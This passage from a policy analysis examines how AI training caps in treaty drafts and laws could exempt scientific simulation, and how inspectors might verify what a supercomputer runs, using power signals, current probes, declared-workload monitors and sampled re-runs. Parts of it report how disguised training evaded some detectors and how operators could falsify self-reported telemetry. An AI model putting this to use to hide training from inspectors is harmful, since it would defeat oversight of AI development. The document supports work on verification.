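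Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think it good enough for a first filter. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they study a site in detail. A cruder measure should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Article 52(2) of the AI Act follows this logic by letting a provider show that its model poses no systemic risk even though it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

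This reply justifies thresholds that trigger duties, but not a ban, since a banned model is never examined more closely. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take. MIRI's drafters would prefer to limit training by ability, but they defend their ban on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they consider a mistake too dangerous to risk.

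The critics' case is stronger for scientific models. Heim and Koessler say that a compute threshold makes sense in a specialised field only if scaling laws hold there. They find little evidence that scaling laws hold for biological tools, which depend more on good data and need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A weather model that took 10^24 FLOP is therefore not known to be more dangerous than one that took 10^21, while a harmful biological model might never come near the cap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also points out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and advises against using compute alone.

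*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only with other measures of risk. Exempting harmless scientific models is compatible with all three positions because it adds other information to the operation count.

### A combined rule

The options can cover some of one another's gaps. A rule that combines them might read:

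1. A training run is a computation that adjusts the parameters of a neural network, or of another general function approximator, to produce a model that people can use on new problems.
2. A training run needs only a notice to the regulator, and no approval, if the finished model will perform a narrow set of scientific or engineering tasks and will not generate language, or images or video from text.
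3. Clause 2 does not cover models that learn mainly from biological sequences.
4. The developer must prove, before the run starts, that clause 2 applies.
5. Clause 2 stops at 10^24 FLOP, counting all training of the same weights. Above that, the regulator decides each case.
6. The exemption ends if anyone trains the model further for tasks outside the notice.

The rule does not consider purpose or location. It uses a narrow definition for most scientific computing, the model's abilities for surrogates and weather models, and case-by-case decisions for the few very large runs. Its operation count would also need to include data generation when the data depends on the current weights and loses most of its value once they change.

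Clause 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the training data and the code. Article 52(2) of the AI Act does the same once a model crosses the threshold, but this clause applies earlier because a cap can't undo a finished run. A weather centre could meet it with a description of its data and output format. A developer whose training data included large amounts of ordinary text would have much more to explain.

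Clause 1 needs the opposite burden of proof. If physicists had to prove that a cosmology simulation was not training, the exclusion would produce almost as much paperwork as the cap. The regulator should have to show that a computation is a training run, as long as the machine's owner keeps the program and a record of the job. If those records are missing, the owner should have to explain.

The ceiling limits the damage from a false claim. If someone disguised a language model as a weather model and stayed below 10^24 FLOP, they would have an unmonitored model of a size that MIRI's draft would have allowed with approval, and which its drafters expect to be safe with today's algorithms. A higher ceiling would allow models that they consider too dangerous to build. If the cap were lowered, the ceiling would have to be lowered too.

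Other proposals need a different ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four treaty proposals with bans that begin at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. For the last two, a ceiling at the ban level would be dangerously high, because a disguised model could use ten times the compute of California's frontier threshold without approval. Both of those proposals start regulating training at 10^25 FLOP, so that would be a safer ceiling.

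Clause 3 is the least satisfactory. It would require approval for a larger version of the genetic study by Ltaief and colleagues, even though that work poses no obvious danger. Leaving the clause out would exempt the narrow models that worry governments most. Because biological tools use relatively little compute, the clause would stop few projects, but it would also miss most of the dangerous ones. Those projects need rules that don't depend on operation counts.

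### Six jobs under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose a public laboratory runs six research jobs on a machine listed in Annex A, each using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than Frontier-E. That is far larger than current 4D-Var and PINN jobs, but the equal sizes show how the wording affects the result when a small operation count doesn't decide it. The columns for purpose, ability, machine and case-by-case approval use MIRI's definition of a training run, and the last column applies the combined rule to jobs ten times as large.

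| Job | Narrow definition | Purpose | Ability | Named machine | Case by case | Combined rule | Combined rule at 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamics simulation | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 4D-Var | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| PINN for one flow | Free | Free | Free | Free | Approval | Free | Free |
| Neural surrogate | Approval | Free | Free | Free | Approval | Notice | Case by case |
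| Language model at a science laboratory | Approval | Free | Approval | Free | Approval | Approval | Banned |
| General model that learns from simulated data | Approval | Free | Approval | Free | Approval | Approval | Banned |

The exemptions for purpose and for named machines both cover all six jobs, including the two general models. They would also stop covering the surrogate if its owner changed, because a car company would fail the purpose test and a university's rented cluster would not be on the list of named machines.

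At the smaller size, the combined rule gives nearly the same results as the ability test alone. The other clauses matter when a job grows, when a model's use changes, or when a developer lies. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the surrogate loses its automatic exemption, and its owner has to persuade a regulator that an airflow model needs that much training.

Apertus corresponds to the fifth job. Public universities and a national supercomputing centre developed it and published it openly, but the combined rule would still have banned it at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. People who find that unreasonable are objecting to the level of the cap, because an exclusion for simulation should not depend on who trained a language model.

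The sixth job is the hardest to classify. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, hopes to train large language models on the national laboratories' simulation data to predict results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Such a model would generate language and would need approval, even if nearly everything it learned was physics. If the laboratory had also spent 10^24 FLOP on simulations it chose in advance, those would not count, and the job would stay below the ban.

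A developer could try to avoid approval by building a model that reads questions in English but answers only in numbers. The model would pass the output-type test, so the exclusion would depend on whether its tasks were narrow. A model that predicts the strength of alloys probably qualifies for the exclusion, but one that answers numerical questions about any science does not. Under clause 4, the developer of the broader model would have to prove otherwise before training it.

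## Checking what a supercomputer is running

The combined rule would let a physicist run a simulation of any size without asking permission. The rule works only if an inspector can check what the computer actually ran. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a computer is running from its code, its owner's declarations or physical signals.

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires the owner of any cluster above the size limit to accept continuous on-site checks of everything its chips do. The version on If Anyone Builds It lists methods the treaty's agency could use, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators could also have to declare their jobs, and the agency could re-run some of them at its own facility. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and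 inspectors must keep verifying that they are off. A supercomputing centre could therefore have to shut down its machine because the checks couldn't distinguish its simulations from training.

An honest operator will hand over logs, code and results. Checking is harder when the operator is dishonest, because the operator controls the machine's software and can disguise many of the signals the machine gives off. The EU and Californian laws depend heavily on what developers report about their own models, but a treaty between rival governments has to account for the possibility that they will lie. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying workloads despite deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem, along with classifying them while protecting customers' privacy.

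### The precision test

Article VII also lets the agency restrict the number formats that chips may use, to distinguish AI from other work. MIRI doesn't explain how this would work. The simplest version would lock a science machine to FP64, the traditional format for simulation, so that any training on it could run only at the chips' FP64 speed.

How much the lock slows training depends on the chip. At benchmark speeds, it would stretch a run of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan from 17 hours to about six days. On Lux, the same run would go from 14 hours to 36 days at peak speed, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a year. Training on LineShine would slow down less than fourfold.

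The lock therefore slows training most on machines with little FP64 capacity, which are also the machines where it hinders physicists most. Lux, a newer machine at the same laboratory as Frontier, has less than a sixth of Frontier's peak FP64 speed. A simulation that stays in FP64 leaves most of Lux's speed unused, so programmers have good reason to use mixed precision, moving as much arithmetic as they can into shorter formats and keeping FP64 for the steps that need it.

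Mixed precision can still give an accurate answer. Suppose a chip that keeps only two digits solves 3x = 1 and gets x = 0.33. The program then calculates in high precision how far 3x is from 1, which is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. The chip solves 3d = 0.01 and gets d = 0.0033, and adding this to the first answer gives 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. In a large problem, nearly all the work is low-precision solving, and only the error check needs more digits. The HPL-MxP benchmark works this way.

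Several large scientific programs do most of their arithmetic outside FP64, including Frontier-E in FP32, the climate emulator in FP16 and the genome study in 8-bit integers. *Minos* (2026), a study that sorts supercomputer jobs by power use and performance, includes a fluid-turbulence code that runs in FP32 on a 990 × 990 × 990 grid. Programmers can also store one precise number as the sum of two less precise ones, so a simulation that needs FP64 accuracy may not use the chip's FP64 circuits.

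An FP64 lock would slow down or stop all of these programs. A looser lock that also allowed FP32 would spare Frontier-E and the turbulence code and still make training on H100s about 15 times slower. But it would block the climate emulator, the genome study and any solver that does its rough work in 16 bits.

Monitoring which number formats a machine uses is more practical than restricting them, at least with an honest operator. A machine that does nearly all its arithmetic in FP64 is almost certainly not training a large model, because training in FP64 would waste most of its capacity. FP16 arithmetic could come from either a language model or the climate emulator, so its presence doesn't show which is running. As more simulation codes adopt mixed precision, fewer will be recognisable by format.

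### Network traffic and steady load

Chips that train a model together each process a different part of the batch, then combine their gradients so that they all apply the same update to the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient takes 14 billion bytes in FP16, and each chip's contribution has to reach all the others. In a flow simulation, each chip holds one block of the grid and needs only the cells along the edges of neighbouring blocks. A block of 500 × 500 × 500 cells has about 1.5 million cells on its six faces. With five FP64 numbers per cell, the chip sends its neighbours about 60 million bytes per step.

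An inspector who could see how much data each chip sent, and where, could often tell AI training from scientific simulation without reading the data. But some simulations also need every chip to exchange data with every other. The turbulence code in *Minos* does, because it relies on Fourier transforms, which combine values from the whole grid. Developers also split large language models across chips in ways that keep much of the traffic within small groups.

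The MIRI draft would let the agency limit the bandwidth between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much more of it than inference does. That could work in a data centre that only runs chatbots. On a scientific supercomputer, the limit would also severely slow any simulation whose parts must exchange data at every step.

Steady, heavy use is an even weaker sign of training. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, but the Frontier-E simulation also kept most of Frontier busy for eight days. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports the power drawn by servers training neural networks. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts, for a server training a 13-billion-parameter language model. The paper describes the load as consistent with physical simulation and other conventional supercomputing work. Servers in the same training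 run also drew nearly the same power, as they do in traditional physical modelling.

### The rhythm of a training run

Changes in power draw within each second may reveal more than the average draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at high power, draw less while they combine their gradients, and then start the next step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this pattern.

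Kimpson and colleagues model a training run as going through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. Five minutes of readings can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart, so a perfectly steady run at 0.8 would show up as a sharp peak. Real runs drift, however, and if a congested network slows the run by 10%, the peak moves to 0.72. That shift is 24 times the smallest difference the readings can resolve, so a test for one fixed frequency would miss the peak. Kimpson and colleagues therefore track the peak as it moves, with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

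The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms on 1% of observations of a facility running inference. It needs only two power readings per second. At that false alarm rate, one meter reporting every five minutes would give about three false alarms a day, so longer observation is better.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well.

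These results come from power traces generated by a mathematical model, not measured at a real facility. The comparison was also between training and inference, whereas checking a scientific supercomputer requires telling training apart from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

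Simulations run in cycles. The Frontier-E simulation took one large step about every 19 minutes, far too slow to resemble training, but crowded regions could need thousands of small steps within each large one. With 1,000 small steps per large step, a new one would start about every 1.1 seconds, in the middle of the range that the model assumes for training. The meter would detect this only if the nodes stayed synchronized, and they became less synchronized as matter clumped together. Still, the example suggests that a supercomputer could trigger false alarms that the tests on inference didn't reveal.

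### Experiments on classifying jobs

Centres have classified their users' jobs for years, mostly to run their machines more efficiently. Tang and colleagues describe several studies, including one from 2020 in which Bang and colleagues sorted jobs from NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre in California, into three broad groups by how they read and wrote files. *Minos* covers simulations, machine learning and two programs that combine them. It groups jobs by their demands on the hardware, so a simulation and a neural network can end up in the same group. A regulator could not tell from either grouping which jobs were training.

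*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test, with 3,430 labelled jobs run on a cluster at MIT. The researchers recorded seven readings from each chip, including its utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. A classifier had to identify the job from about 60 seconds of readings. The best one, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote on the answer), used 28 numbers that describe how the seven readings vary together. It was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job but only 82% on the first minute, probably because many programs begin by loading data in similar ways.

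All 26 classes in this test are neural networks, such as different sizes of an image-recognition model. The result shows that ordinary usage records carry a lot of information, but not whether they can separate training from a simulation. This kind of classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it would label a new climate code as one of the 26 networks.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used electrical current to identify what a single NVIDIA H200 chip was running. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest first classified the work as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was 97% accurate on language models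 it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

The classifier relies heavily on the step in which the chip updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes, and the signal has a distinct mix of frequencies. Most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about 10 million readings per second to 38,000.

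The 25 other workloads were small building blocks, such as a matrix multiplication, a Fourier transform, a sort or an idle chip, each run in a loop on a single chip. A full simulation moves between many such operations and waits for data from other chips, and memory limits much of its work. Some of its less active phases could look like a weight update. The 97% figure is therefore encouraging for recognising language-model training, but it is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake a cosmology code for training.

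Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. Each time, they trained the classifier on three of them and tested it on the remaining one. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at the weight update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

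Gargiulo and Kulp's probe belongs to the inspector, and if the operator is dishonest, that matters more than the probe's accuracy. A 2026 study they discuss, by Rahman and Tajdari, identified training with about 98% accuracy from readings that chips report about themselves, but caught only 43% in the hardest disguised case. Software under the operator's control reads those values, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. The same is true of performance counters, which record how many operations of each format a chip has done. Frontier-E's team used such counters to measure its speed, and a centre could offer them as good evidence that it ran simulations, but only to an inspector who trusted the centre.

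### Checking a job against its declaration

Building a classifier requires knowing what training looks like, but another approach is to check only whether the machine is doing what its owner declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's current while it was idle or running inference, and fitted a model only to those recordings. The model then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from them.

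This approach flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, typically three seconds after training began. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and one small language model, and the simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

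The list of declared work would be hard to keep up to date for a supercomputer. Kimpson had three kinds of declared work, but a science centre has hundreds of users who change their programs all the time. When he left one kind of declared inference out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of that inference. The same would happen at a centre whenever someone installed a new physics code, unless inspectors recorded each new version before it ran.

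Errors in the recordings can also make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm. In one faulty set-up, it missed all 188 periods of hidden training. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on a job the inspector knows is training. In that test, the working monitor flagged every window and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. The test doesn't expose every kind of fault.

False alarms also increase with the number of chips. Frontier has 37,632 graphics processors. If each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 4,300 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate is uncertain, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce about 100 a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the readings from all the chips in a job before acting on any of them.

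### Reading the code and re-running the job

An inspector can use source code to answer most of the questions that physical signals leave open, including whether the program adjusts a neural network's weights, where the data comes from, and what the finished model will produce. Inspectors need this information to exempt narrow models under the combined rule, because a power meter cannot distinguish a network that is learning air flow from a similar one that is learning English.

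Companies that rent out computers already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that this information is probably enough to recognise the training of a very large model and estimate how many operations it used. But verifying what kind of data a customer trains on currently requires access to the customer's code and data.

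Public supercomputing centres usually know more about their users' work than cloud companies do, because scientists describe their projects when they apply for time, and the scheduling software logs which nodes each job used and for how long. An inspector can check whether these records are consistent. If a team declares a simulation of 10^22 FLOP but holds nearly all of Frontier for three days, it needs to explain the discrepancy, because at the speed of the Frontier-E simulation the machine would have done about ten times as much. The size of saved files can also help distinguish simulation from training. Frontier-E wrote at least 150 trillion bytes each time it saved its state, whereas a language model with 70 billion parameters needs less than one trillion, even with the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight.

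The inspector still has to confirm that the declared program is the one that ran. The MIRI draft proposes re-running declared jobs and comparing the results. Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the agency would have to re-run a random sample of short slices of the jobs.

Suppose a training run fills k slices of a machine's year, and the agency re-runs a randomly chosen fraction p of all slices. The chance of missing every slice of the training run is (1 − p)^k. To catch it with 95% probability, the agency needs

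p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

At its HPL-MxP speed, El Capitan takes 17 one-hour slices to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so p is 16%. The table gives this fraction for other totals and slice lengths.

| Hidden training run | Time on El Capitan | Share of the year to re-run, one-hour slices | Share of the year to re-run, one-minute slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 hours | about 80% | 3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 17 hours | 16% | 0.3% |
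| 10^25 FLOP | 7 days | 1.8% | 0.03% |

The check takes far less computing with short slices, but each slice has to start from a saved state of the program. Frontier-E saved its state about every 19 minutes. At that interval, the agency would have to re-run 5.5% of El Capitan's year, or 20 days of work by the whole machine, to catch a run of 10^24 FLOP. A real training run would be slower than the benchmark, so it would fill more slices and be somewhat easier to find.

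The agency would also need a very large computer, because holding 150 trillion bytes takes the memory of nearly 1,900 H100s. The agency could borrow the inspected machine instead, but then it would rely on hardware that the operator controls.

A re-run may not match the original exactly even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In FP64, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A different machine may add the same numbers in a different order, and in a weather simulation the differences grow until the forecasts disagree completely. The differences stay small over a short slice of the run, so the agency could accept results that agree within a set margin. The results of a training run declared as a simulation would fall far outside that margin.

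### Classified simulations

The United States can't give an international agency the source code, input data or results of El Capitan's warhead simulations, so the agency can't re-run those jobs at its own facility. Even physical signals may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from such signals, and a fast probe on El Capitan's chips might similarly reveal something about a warhead code. A slow meter on the whole building would reveal much less, but Kimpson and colleagues have tested that method only on simulated data.

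The MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites because militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring. MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that other countries might see the different treatment as unfair. There are two precedents in arms control. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain missile plants without entering the plants. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

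Researchers in nuclear arms control have also studied how to confirm that a container holds a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. One approach puts the detector's electronics in a sealed box that displays only "pass" or "fail". A monitor like Kimpson's could work the same way on El Capitan by comparing the current with recordings of declared warhead codes and showing only whether there was an alarm. But both governments would have to trust the box. The foreign government would also have to believe, without being able to inspect the codes, that only warhead codes were running when the box made its reference recordings.

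The precision lock might be more useful here than anywhere else, because it doesn't require anyone to see a program or its results. If the warhead codes do most of their work in FP64, they would lose little speed. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the lock was in place, and the lock would slow training but not prevent it.
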